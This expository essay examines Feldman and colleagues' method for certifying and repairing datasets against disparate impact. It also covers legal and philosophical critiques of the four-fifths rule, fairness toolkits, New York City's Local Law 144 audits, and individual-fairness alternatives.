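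*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) gives an example of the danger. A model was trained to process text in a way that hid a protected attribute from a predictor, whose accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the level of chance. A second predictor of the same design, trained on the same data, then reached 56.0%. If the groups were the same size, these accuracies correspond to BERs of 0.51 and 0.44. At the hiring example's threshold of 0.469, Bob would have certified the data using the first predictor but not the second.

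Simple methods sometimes predict a protected attribute as well as more powerful ones. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compares five predictors, from logistic regression to a neural network with two hidden layers, on a model's internal representation of census data. All five did equally well. But the model's processing may have made the attribute easier for simple methods to predict, so the result only weakly supports using a simple method on raw columns.

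Feldman and colleagues see the test's dependence on the predictor as an advantage, since better learning methods will make the test more sensitive. Researchers still use the basic approach. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), for example, trains an approximately optimal predictor of the protected attribute. Bob has to test his predictor on people it was not trained on. Otherwise a flexible method could memorise every row and appear to predict race perfectly from columns that carry no information about it.

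### The experiment

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three datasets.

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Race (white or non-white) | Score of at least 70% on a promotion exam |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Age (split at 25) | Good credit risk |
| Adult | 48,842 | Gender | Income above $50,000 |

The Ricci data come from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about firefighters' exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. For simplicity, the experiment counts everyone who passed as promoted, although some were not. It splits the German Credit customers at age 25 as a deliberate worst case, because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination with that split. Adult contains American census records from 1994, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

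Before running the test, Feldman and colleagues removed any other protected attributes and every column whose categories have no natural order, because their repair method cannot handle such columns. In the Adult dataset, this removed the column for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife", so they ran the test without the most obvious proxy for gender.

Feldman et al. (2015) used the original version of each dataset and 20 versions that they had partly or fully repaired to hide the protected attribute. Across these versions, group membership ranged from fairly easy to nearly impossible to predict.

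Feldman et al. used three standard classifiers, all set to give the classes equal weight. Two of them, logistic regression and a linear SVM, predict from a weighted sum of the attributes. The third, Gaussian naive Bayes, assumes that each attribute follows a bell curve within each class and is independent of the others. For every version of the data, they measured how well a classifier predicted the protected attribute. They also measured the selection ratio when a classifier predicted the outcome, such as income.

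If the test works, every dataset with a BER above the threshold should produce a selection ratio above 0.8. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly says that classifiers above the threshold will have disparate impact, but the chart's caption is correct.) The results mostly matched this prediction. The only exceptions were a few cases very close to the threshold, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to error in estimating β.

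Some datasets failed the test even though a particular classifier had a ratio above 0.8. Feldman and colleagues do not count these as mistakes, because a certificate has to hold for all classifiers. For each dataset that failed, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio close to or below 0.8. Some cases that failed only narrowly had ratios below 0.8. Feldman and colleagues take both findings as signs that the threshold is not too cautious.

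The naive Bayes results on Adult are less reassuring, because in several repaired versions the BER for predicting gender stayed at 0.5 while the selection ratio for predicting income kept improving with further repair. Feldman and colleagues explain that BER cannot go higher than 0.5. But if 0.5 had been the lowest possible BER, the attributes would have had the same distribution in both groups, and every selection ratio would have been 1, apart from sampling error. The changing ratios suggest that the columns still held information about gender that naive Bayes did not detect.

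Ricci provides weak evidence because only about 39 of its 118 people were used for testing, so a single promotion can noticeably change the ratio. The larger datasets are more informative, but the same three methods served both as Bob's predictors and as the classifiers he was guarding against. A pattern too complicated for these methods to use in predicting gender was probably also too complicated for them to use in predicting income. A harder test would have paired a simple predictor with a more flexible classifier, such as a large collection of decision trees.

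## Repairing a dataset so that groups look alike

If Bob refuses to certify a dataset, Alice can ask for a repaired copy. Deleting every column that helps to predict the protected attribute could remove information she needs. For example, a test on which one group scores lower may still separate strong applicants from weak ones within each group. Feldman and colleagues therefore keep these columns and change the values in each until every group has the same distribution. They leave the recorded decisions, C, unchanged so that Alice can still train a classifier to predict them.

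### The repair in three steps

The method repairs one numerical column at a time:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group that scores no higher than they do.
2. Find the score at that rank in every group, and take the median of those scores.
3. Give the person that median as their new score.

Two functions do this work. The cumulative distribution function of group x, written F_x, turns a score into a rank. The quantile function, F_x⁻¹, turns a rank back into a score, so F_x⁻¹(0.5) is the score in the middle of the group. Taking the median of the groups' quantile functions at every rank gives the quantile function of a new distribution, A, which Feldman and colleagues call the "median" distribution. A person in group x with score y then receives

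repaired score = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y))

With two groups, the median of the two scores is the point halfway between them.

The paper illustrates this with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's follow one with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. On a bell curve, a person's rank depends only on how many standard deviations they are above or below the mean. A woman z standard deviations above the women's mean has 550 + 100z points, and a man at the same rank among men has 400 + 50z. The repair gives both of them the score halfway between, 475 + 75z, so the repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75 in both groups.

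A man with 500 points is two standard deviations above the men's mean, and a woman needs 750 to be equally far above the women's. The repair changes both scores to 625. The paper calls this position the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is nearer the 98th. A woman who also scored 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's mean, and her score drops to 437.5.

Two people with the same original score therefore end up 187.5 points apart. A man who scored 450 ends up above the woman who scored 500, because his new score is 550. The repair treats the whole gap between the groups as irrelevant to the decision, whatever its cause. Altering scores by group is also legally risky, as *Ricci* suggests.

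### Why the median distribution

Feldman and colleagues wanted to change the data as little as possible, and they measure change by the earthmover distance. If a distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least work needed to shovel it into the shape of another heap, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. For a single numerical column, the cheapest plan moves the lowest score to the lowest, the next to the next, and so on. The distance is therefore the average gap between the scores at the same rank:

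d(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du

In the SAT example, the distance between women's and men's scores is about 150 points. The repair moves each group's scores by about 75 points on average, mostly down for women and mostly up for men.

Lemma 5.1 in the paper states that no other distribution has a smaller total distance to the groups than A. The distance adds up the gaps at each rank, so we can find the best target for each rank separately. Suppose three groups have scores of 400, 450 and 600 at some rank. A target of 450 is 50 + 0 + 150 = 200 points away in total. Raising or lowering it by one point brings it closer to one score but further from the other two, so the total rises. The mean of the three scores, about 483, would give a total of about 233.

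With two groups, the lemma doesn't determine a single target. If the scores at some rank are 500 and 750, any target from 500 to 750 gives a total distance of 250. Alice could leave the women's scores alone and move all the men's to match, and the total distance would be the same.

Del Barrio and colleagues give a reason to prefer a target in between. They minimise squared distances, so one large move counts for more than two moves half its size. Moving both 500 and 750 to 625 gives a total of 125² + 125² = 31,250, while moving 500 to 750 gives 250² = 62,500. The distribution with the smallest total is called the Wasserstein barycenter, and with equal weights for two groups it is the same as A. Del Barrio and colleagues instead weight the groups by size, which puts the target nearer the larger group. If 60% of the test-takers were men, 500 and 750 would both become 600.

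### What the theorem proves

Theorem 5.1 states that the repaired column has the same distribution in every group, and that people keep their order within their own group.

The first part follows because people with the same rank within their own groups receive the same score, so every score is equally common in each group. Bob therefore cannot predict group membership from this column with a BER below 0.5, and any rule that uses only this column selects the groups at equal rates.

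The second part holds because the median never falls as the rank rises. Each group's score at a higher rank is at least as high, so the median of those scores is too.

The proof covers a single column. Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately, so a combination of repaired columns can still reveal a person's group.

### The Texas comparison

A cut-off on a single fully repaired column selects the same top share of every group. In the SAT example, a cut-off of 550 selects the top 16% of women and the top 16% of men. Feldman and colleagues liken their method to a Texas admissions policy.

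Texas law requires public universities to admit state residents who finish in the top 10% of their high school class. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the University of Texas at Austin has a stricter threshold because a 2009 change in the law let it limit automatic admissions to 75% of each first-year class. Its threshold fell from the top 6% to the top 5% for students entering in fall 2026. UT Austin (2025) kept it at 5% for 2027.

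Under this policy, a student is ranked against classmates, much as a repaired score depends on a person's rank within their group. A student in the top 5% at a struggling school gets in even if their test scores would be ordinary elsewhere. The groups are schools, so the university does not need to know anyone's race. In Texas, the school a student attends is correlated with race, and Feldman and colleagues use the example to show that a repair can group people by a proxy for the protected attribute.

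But selecting the same share of students from each school gives a weaker guarantee. It would select the same share of each race if every school had students of only one race. In a mixed school, it does nothing about a racial gap in class rank.

### Partial repair

A full repair is likely to make Alice's classifier less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues also offer two versions of partial repair. In both, she chooses the amount of repair, λ, between 0 (none) and 1 (full).

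The geometric repair moves each score a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value:

partly repaired score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score

With λ at 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. According to Theorem 5.2, this partial repair moves each group λ times as far, in earthmover distance, as a full repair would, and people again keep their order within their group.

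Moving scores halfway does not make selection rates nearly equal. The table shows what a cut-off of 550 would do in the SAT example.

| Repair | Women: mean (standard deviation) | Men: mean (standard deviation) | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 (100) | 400 (50) | 50% | 0.1% |
| Half | 512.5 (87.5) | 437.5 (62.5) | 33% | 4% |
| Full | 475 (75) | 475 (75) | 16% | 16% |

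After half repair, men's selection rate is still only about a ninth of women's.

Del Barrio and colleagues found cases where even a nearly full geometric repair does nothing to hide which group people belong to. To take one of them with simpler numbers, suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 20 and 30 and the other's between 70 and 80. A full repair would put both groups between 45 and 55. An 80% repair puts the first group between 40 and 50 and the second between 50 and 60, so Bob can still identify everyone's group by checking which side of 50 they are on. Prediction depends on how much the groups overlap, so moving them closer together doesn't make it harder until they do.

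Their alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired score with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. At λ = 0.8, at least 80% of each group's distribution then matches the other's, so no predictor can have a BER below 0.4. However, because the scores to change are chosen at random, a woman with 750 might drop to 625 while a woman with 700 keeps her score and overtakes her.

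The combinatorial repair, Feldman and colleagues' other version, moves each person's value through a sorted list of the column's existing values instead of along the number line. Suppose a column contains only the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, and a full repair would change someone's 100 to 10. A half repair moves them from fifth place on the list to third, which is 30. The geometric version would give them 55, which nobody in the data has. The difference could matter for a column such as number of children, where fractions make no sense.

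The paper's formal definition is narrower than this, because it allows only scores that some group has at the person's own rank. With two groups there are only two such scores, so a man with 500 could only stay there or move to 750. In their experiments, however, Feldman and colleagues used the full list of valid values.

The combinatorial repair can also reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that a larger λ always makes the protected attribute harder to predict under this method, but do not prove it. The two versions gave similar results in their experiments, so the choice may matter little in practice.

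### Working with real data

The formulas assume that each group has someone at every rank, which is never true of real data. Feldman and colleagues therefore sort each group into buckets by score. The smallest group determines the number of buckets, and they split each larger group into the same number. The median score in each bucket represents that group at that rank. Here is an example with four minority and eight majority applicants.

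| Bucket | Minority score | Majority scores | Majority median | Repaired score for everyone in the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55, 65 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 70, 74 | 72 | 61 |
| 3 | 60 | 80, 84 | 82 | 71 |
| 4 | 70 | 90, 98 | 94 | 82 |

The repair gives the majority applicants with scores of 90 and 98 the same score, 82. It has created ties like this one, but no applicant has overtaken another in the same group.

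The groups match exactly here because eight is divisible by four. With 400 minority and 600 majority applicants, some buckets would hold one majority applicant and others two, so the repaired scores would not be equally common in both groups. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that giving each person a single new value generally leaves such mismatches when group sizes differ. They remove the mismatches by splitting a person into several weighted copies, each with its own repaired value.

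People can only be ranked in a column whose values have an order, so Feldman and colleagues also dropped the unordered categories and turned the ordered ones into whole numbers. They rescaled every remaining column to run from 0 to 1. This preparation can affect the results. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares several fairness methods on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, preparing the data the same way for each method. The repair sometimes made both fairness and predictive performance slightly worse, which the paper attributes to preparation that did not meet the repair's requirements.

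Feldman and colleagues protect two attributes at once by treating each combination as a group. In the Adult data, they repaired the columns across white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. They compared each of the last three groups with white men and reported the average of the three selection ratios. This average can be above four-fifths even when one of the ratios is below it. For example, ratios of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.83. Combining attributes also makes the groups smaller. If the smallest has 20 people, there are only 20 buckets, and everyone in the dataset receives one of 20 scores.

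The repair is still commonly used under the name Disparate Impact Remover, and *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) includes it among four widely studied ways of altering data before training. The fairness toolkit AIF360 has a version that lets users set λ but accepts only one protected attribute, so protecting both race and sex requires first combining them into one column.

The toolkit's documentation also warns that new data will get the same treatment as the training data only if each group's distribution is the same in both. If an employer's applicants next year are stronger than this year's, the same raw score will have a different rank and a different repaired value. The employer also has to know each new applicant's group to repair their score. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends full repair to scores that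 the sample does not contain by interpolating smoothly between the points in the sample.

### Using the repair to audit a model

Three of the paper's five authors later helped adapt the repair to study models that an outsider can run but not inspect. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) wanted to measure how much a model relies on an attribute, including through proxies. The usual method is to scramble one column and see how much accuracy falls. If a lender's model uses postcodes instead of race, this method would find no influence of race, because scrambling the race column leaves the postcodes intact.

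Adler and colleagues instead repair all the other columns so that none of them reveals the attribute, then run the existing model on the altered data. They measure the attribute's influence by how much the model's accuracy falls. They repeat this with λ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The attribute can be anything, from race to a chemical property. If it is numeric, they first divide its values into bins and treat each bin as a group.

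Feldman et al. also handle unordered categories. For each category, their method takes the median of the groups' shares as the target, then moves as few people as possible to reach it. If 60% of one group and 20% of another live in the same district, the target is 40%, so the method reassigns a third of the first group's residents there to another district in the data. Because the categories have no order to preserve, it does not matter which residents the method picks.

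Adler and colleagues tested the audit on 6,000 artificial items, split into two classes by row number. Column A held the row number, B held twice that number, and C held its negative. A decision tree, a model that sorts items through a series of yes-or-no questions, used only A and classified every item correctly. An earlier method that looks for direct influence found that only A mattered. In the audit, removing the influence of A, B or C cut accuracy to between 50% and 53%, close to guessing. This result correctly shows that the model uses the information in B, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model reads column B.

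On the Adult data, removing the influence of race changed 8% of a decision tree's predictions, and removing the influence of sex changed 13%. For capital gains, the figure was 44%. Education appears twice in the data, once as a category and once as a number. The figure was 35% for both versions, as expected, since they carry the same information.

In the longer journal version, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017) studied COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not run it, so they trained a decision tree and an SVM to imitate its low, medium and high scores for 6,172 people in Florida. Each model matched the real score only about 63% of the time. Removing the influence of race lowered that figure by 24 percentage points for the decision tree and by 6 points for the SVM. This fourfold difference makes it hard to draw conclusions about COMPAS itself,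 and Adler and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of their technique.

The audit has the same main weakness as the repair. It alters one column at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all of an attribute's influence, and it may understate how much a model depends on race. But it has a clear advantage over the original use of the repair, because the altered scores are used only to test the model and nobody gains or loses a job because of them.

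## The objection that a ratio does not decide a legal case

The certification test and the repair both aim for a selection ratio above 0.8. But an employer with such a ratio can still lose a disparate impact case, and one with a lower ratio can win. Watkins and Chen first made this objection in 2022, in an earlier version of their paper with Michael McKenna. They accuse computer scientists of "epistemic trespassing", which means passing judgement in a field without the competence to do so.

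Critics first object to the name. "Disparate impact" can mean a body of law, or a finding by a court or regulator that someone has violated it. Since 2015 it has also meant a metric, because Feldman and colleagues wrote that a dataset "has disparate impact" if its selection ratio is 0.8 or less. A company that calculates the metric may believe it knows how a court or regulator would rule.

### From the Guidelines to the 2015 definition

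Watkins and Chen rewrite the Guidelines' sentence on the four-fifths rule one change at a time until it becomes the 2015 definition.

| The Guidelines | The 2015 definition | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies "generally" treat a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact | The enforcement agency and its discretion |
| Employment decisions | Any yes-or-no decision | Employment |
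| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Any attribute with two values | Differences among minority groups |
| Comparison with the highest group's rate | Comparison with the majority's rate | Groups that do better than the majority |
| Applicants, with allowances for who applied | The rows of the dataset | The relevant population |

The change from evidence to definition matters most, because the rule was only a guide for investigators. In 1978 the head of the EEOC expected up to 80,000 investigations a year, and the agencies soon explained in a set of questions and answers that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition". Watkins and Chen could find no deeper justification for the 80% figure. They quote an account in which the Californians who devised the rule chose 80% as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The Californians wanted a test that staff could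 apply without statistics.

Dropping the rule's restriction to employment also matters, because other areas of civil rights law have not adopted the rule. Federal fair lending regulations do not mention it in this context. According to the Justice Department's manual on Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, the rule does not suit some disparities. Feldman and colleagues tried their test on three datasets, of which only the firefighters' exams involved an employment decision.

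The changes to the groups are easier to reverse, because a programmer can keep the groups separate and divide each group's rate by the highest rate, as the Guidelines do.

The relevant population is harder to recover, because it may not be in the data. Suppose a fire department receives applications from 200 men and 20 women and hires half of each. The selection ratio is 1. If 30% of the qualified workers nearby are women, someone should ask why so few applied, but the answer is not in these 220 rows. Courts have no fixed rule for choosing the population. Watkins and Chen cite a 2019 case, *Alexander v. Edgewood Management*, in which the plaintiff lost after choosing a population that was too broad. In *Griggs*, however, the Supreme Court accepted figures for the whole of North Carolina.

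### When the ratio and a significance test disagree

Courts usually care more about statistical significance than about the four-fifths rule. A significance test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one if the employer's practice gave both groups the same chance of selection. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, analysts conventionally call the gap significant, though courts have also used cut-offs of 1% and 10%.

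For reasonably large groups, the calculation is

z = (π1 − π0) / √(π(1 − π)(1/n1 + 1/n0))

where π is the selection rate for everyone together, and n1 and n0 are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by luck. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The first two employers below come from *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024). The third is a larger invented employer.

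| | Small employer | Medium employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 3 of 10 | 30 of 100 | 600 of 2,000 |
| Women hired | 2 of 10 | 20 of 100 | 510 of 2,000 |
| Selection ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| z | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Significant at 5% | No | No | Yes |

A small employer that fills five jobs from ten men and ten women cannot pass the four-fifths test. One sex must get at least three of the jobs, so the lower selection rate is at most two-thirds of the higher. The 2015 definition leaves out the Guidelines' exception for such small numbers.

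Raghavan and Kim rightly consider the medium employer's disparity clearly more meaningful than the small employer's. But chance alone would still produce a gap as large as the medium employer's about 10% of the time. At the same hiring rates, the gap would be statistically significant only with about 145 or more applicants of each sex.

The large employer passes the four-fifths rule, although chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in a thousand tries. Had it hired women at the same rate as men, it would have hired 90 more women. A federal court in Iowa faced a similar conflict between the rule and significance tests in *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021). According to Watkins and Chen, the court decided that passing the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence, and that significance tests were enough for the first step of the case against the employer.

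Significance tests also have weaknesses. With about 77,000 applicants in each group, even selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, and widely used screening software could easily process that many people. Two respectable tests can also give different results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's expert used a chi-squared test and found one.

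*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) showed that the four-fifths rule can often lead to large errors in both directions, flagging employers who treat groups alike and clearing employers who do not. Peresie (2009), in *Toward a Coherent Test for Disparate Impact Discrimination*, adds that the rule and significance tests frequently give opposite results, so a judge can choose whichever supports a preferred outcome. She proposes that courts combine them, using significance tests to show that the practice probably caused the disparity and the four-fifths rule to show that the disparity was large enough to matter.

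Requiring a plaintiff to satisfy both tests would protect employers from false alarms. But at the usual cut-offs, none of the three employers in the table, including the large one, would have to justify its hiring. Peresie accepts that choosing the cut-offs is a policy decision about who should bear the risk of error.

### Causation and justification

Neither test can identify the practice that caused a disparity. The employer from earlier sections hired 240 of 600 majority applicants and 100 of 400 minority applicants. The selection ratio is 0.625 and z is 4.9, so both tests flag the result. But suppose that screening software let through exactly half of each group, and managers then hired 240 of the remaining 300 majority applicants and 100 of the remaining 200 minority applicants. The whole disparity would then come from the managers' decisions, but a dataset that records only the final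 decisions would not show this. Statistical significance therefore shows less than Peresie suggests, because it makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not identify the cause.

American plaintiffs must establish this causal link. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court described a "robust causality requirement" that protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. European law is less demanding. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) notes that it has no equivalent of the American duty to identify the specific practice at fault.

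The selection ratio also does not help a court judge business necessity. That question could be the main dispute in a case about hiring software, because a vendor that trained its model to predict job performance will probably have some evidence that the scores predict it. The plaintiff's last option is then to propose a less discriminatory alternative, and Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed that way.

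A better threshold would not remove these difficulties. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue that dealing with discrimination by data mining will require re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. They describe a tension between anticlassification, the theory that the law should stop people from making decisions by race or sex, and antisubordination, the theory that it should undo the disadvantages of groups that have been held down. A supporter of the first may object to a group-by-group correction that a supporter of the second would demand.

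### The 80% threshold in fairness toolkits

Watkins and Chen worry that software has spread the confusion between the metric and the law. In February 2022 they surveyed seven fairness toolkits, programs developers use to check their models for bias.

| Toolkit | Name for the selection ratio or a similar measure | Suggested an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
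| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes |
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No |
| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disparate impact | Yes |
| FairPlay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Some of the documentation misstated the law. Audit-AI's documentation described a ratio above 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". FairPlay's product was for mortgage lending, where the four-fifths rule has no official role.

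Aequitas treated any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25, the passing range of the symmetrical ratio, as fair. A tutorial for AIF360 used almost the same range. But Aequitas also applied its range to other measures, such as the false positive rate, for which the Guidelines provide no basis.

Watkins and Chen stress that developers had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times. Fairlearn, the one toolkit they praise for avoiding both the name and the threshold, accounted for more than half of those downloads. But they also found a Fairlearn user who looked for a threshold, found none, and took 80% from AIF360.

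They reprinted the same figures in 2024, so the survey describes the toolkits as of early 2022. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) still describes Aequitas as assessing disparities against specified thresholds. The confusion also extends beyond software. In a paper about bringing law and computer science together, Kirat and colleagues write that a ratio below 80% "indicates a discriminatory situation", although they add in a footnote that the rule's relevance is disputed.

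Watkins and Chen's deeper concern is that a developer who mistakes the metric for the law may think that changing the data until the ratio passes has solved the legal problem. Several toolkits offer the 2015 repair, which changes data in this way. Raghavan and Kim describe a similar practice among firms that build hiring models. The firms test a model, remove the attributes that contribute most to the disparity, rebuild it, and repeat until it passes. This may reduce a real disparity, but it can also help a firm avoid scrutiny without learning why the disparity arose.

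### What the 2015 paper claimed

Feldman and colleagues were more careful than some of their readers, stating that disparate impact is not in itself illegal and acknowledging that their definition ignores statistical significance. Their theorem about the selection ratio is mathematical, so no court decision can make it false. The paper's title, *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, is harder to defend because it sounds like a promise of legal safety.

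Watkins and Chen credit Feldman et al. with a different caveat, that they chose the four-fifths value for "notational convenience only". This misreads the 2015 paper, which uses that phrase to explain why the majority is the "positive" group.

Watkins and Chen also go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. Raghavan and Kim, who are just as critical of the rule, cite *M.O.C.H.A. Society v. City of Buffalo* (2012) as a case in which a ratio below four-fifths was enough for the plaintiff's first step. They conclude that a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient, which leaves it some value as evidence.

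Part of the objection has a technical answer, because the certification test works for any cut-off. With 2,000 applicants of each sex and a 30% selection rate for men, the gap stops being statistically significant once women's rate reaches about 27.2%, a ratio of roughly 0.91. Bob could use 0.91 as the cut-off instead of 0.8. With women selected at 27.2%, the balanced error rate needed for certification would rise from 0.466 to 0.486. The higher cut-off would leave him less room for measurement error, and it would still not address causation or business necessity.

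### New York City's Local Law 144

Some regulators require employers to calculate the ratio. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

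The audit must include an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. This is closer to the Guidelines than the 2015 definition is. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.6 does not violate it as long as the employer publishes the figure. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that the measure appeals to regulators because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. The paper also calls the ratio limited and misleading when it is the only measure of fairness.

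Many tools give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. For these, the audit compares the shares of each group that score above the median of the whole sample. Raghavan and Kim point out that a ratio depends on where the cut-off falls, and the median can be far from the one an employer uses. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean is 60 for the majority and 58 for the minority. About 54% of the majority and 46% of the minority score above the median, so the ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score above 75, the shares are 6.7% and 4.5%, and the ratio drops to 0.67.

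Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 audit reports had found that 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, an audit with 15 ratios would have a 46% chance of including at least one low ratio.

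Missing data make the published ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 45% of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50% of the most selected group, so the published ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be from 45/150, if none of them were selected, to 95/150, if all of them were. The ratio could then be from 0.6 to 1.27. By this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They admit that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

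The audits can also easily omit the relevant population. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. Auditors can use test data if there are too few real records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit contains no information about how the tool treats applicants.

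Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The rest are not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools do.

Enforcement has been weak. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The city had received only two complaints in two years. A likely reason is that applicants often do not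 know that an automated tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and more checks that do not wait for a complaint.

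## The objection that equal selection rates are the wrong goal

The selection ratio could be a poor measure of fairness even if courts adopted it as the legal standard. Computer scientists call a ratio of 1 demographic parity, and a full repair is meant to achieve it in each column. Critics object that an employer can select equal shares of two groups and still treat people unfairly, and that equal shares are sometimes themselves unfair.

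### Choosing the wrong people

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a firm that wants the most talented students and recruits from economics. In the majority's culture the most talented students go into finance, but in the minority's culture they go into science and engineering. The firm could hire equal shares of both groups and still end up with the minority's weaker students.

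An employer could also deliberately hire unqualified minority applicants to build a case against hiring more. Dwork and colleagues report a milder version, in which some firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, replies that the disparity reappears if the auditor counts hires instead of interviews. Counting hires does reveal the disparity in that case, but not if the employer hires the weak candidates.

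The certification test does not protect against this, because it limits only selection rates. The repair gives more protection against deliberately bad choices, because a cut-off on a repaired column selects the top of each group. It would not help the firm that recruits from economics. If a column recorded how much economics each student had taken, the repair would preserve the order of students within the minority group, which puts the weaker ones first.

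Dwork and colleagues propose to start from individuals instead of groups. Their method needs a metric, d(x, y), which measures how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. The employer gives each person a probability of selection, p, and must satisfy

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a job can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The rule uses probabilities because a fixed cut-off would give opposite answers to nearly identical people on either side of it.

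Treating similar people similarly sometimes leads to equal selection rates anyway. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap this condition allows between two groups' rates is the earthmover distance between the groups, calculated with the same metric that measures how similar people are. If the groups are 0.05 apart, their rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. If they are 0.4 apart, the gap can reach 40 points, and an employer who insists on equal rates may have to treat similar people differently.

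Dwork and colleagues admit that the hard part is finding a metric for how similar two people are. They also suggest that affirmative action may call for a different metric, one that treats the strongest members of one group as similar to the strongest members of the other, because unequal access to resources can leave potential undeveloped. The repair does much the same by giving the same score to people who rank equally within their groups. Its defenders can therefore accept that similar people deserve similar treatment and argue that rank within a group is the right measure of similarity.

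### Equality of opportunity

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define equality of opportunity as selecting the same share of qualified people from every group. Qualified people are those who would repay the loan or do the job well. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires selecting the same share of unqualified people from every group.

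Suppose that the employer from earlier sections has 340 jobs to fill and that 100 of its 400 minority applicants and 240 of its 600 majority applicants are qualified.

| | Perfect selection | Equal rates, best candidates | Equal rates, random minority hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants hired | 100 | 136 | 136 |
| Majority applicants hired | 240 | 204 | 204 |
| Selection ratio | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
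| Share of qualified minority hired | 100% | 100% | 34% |
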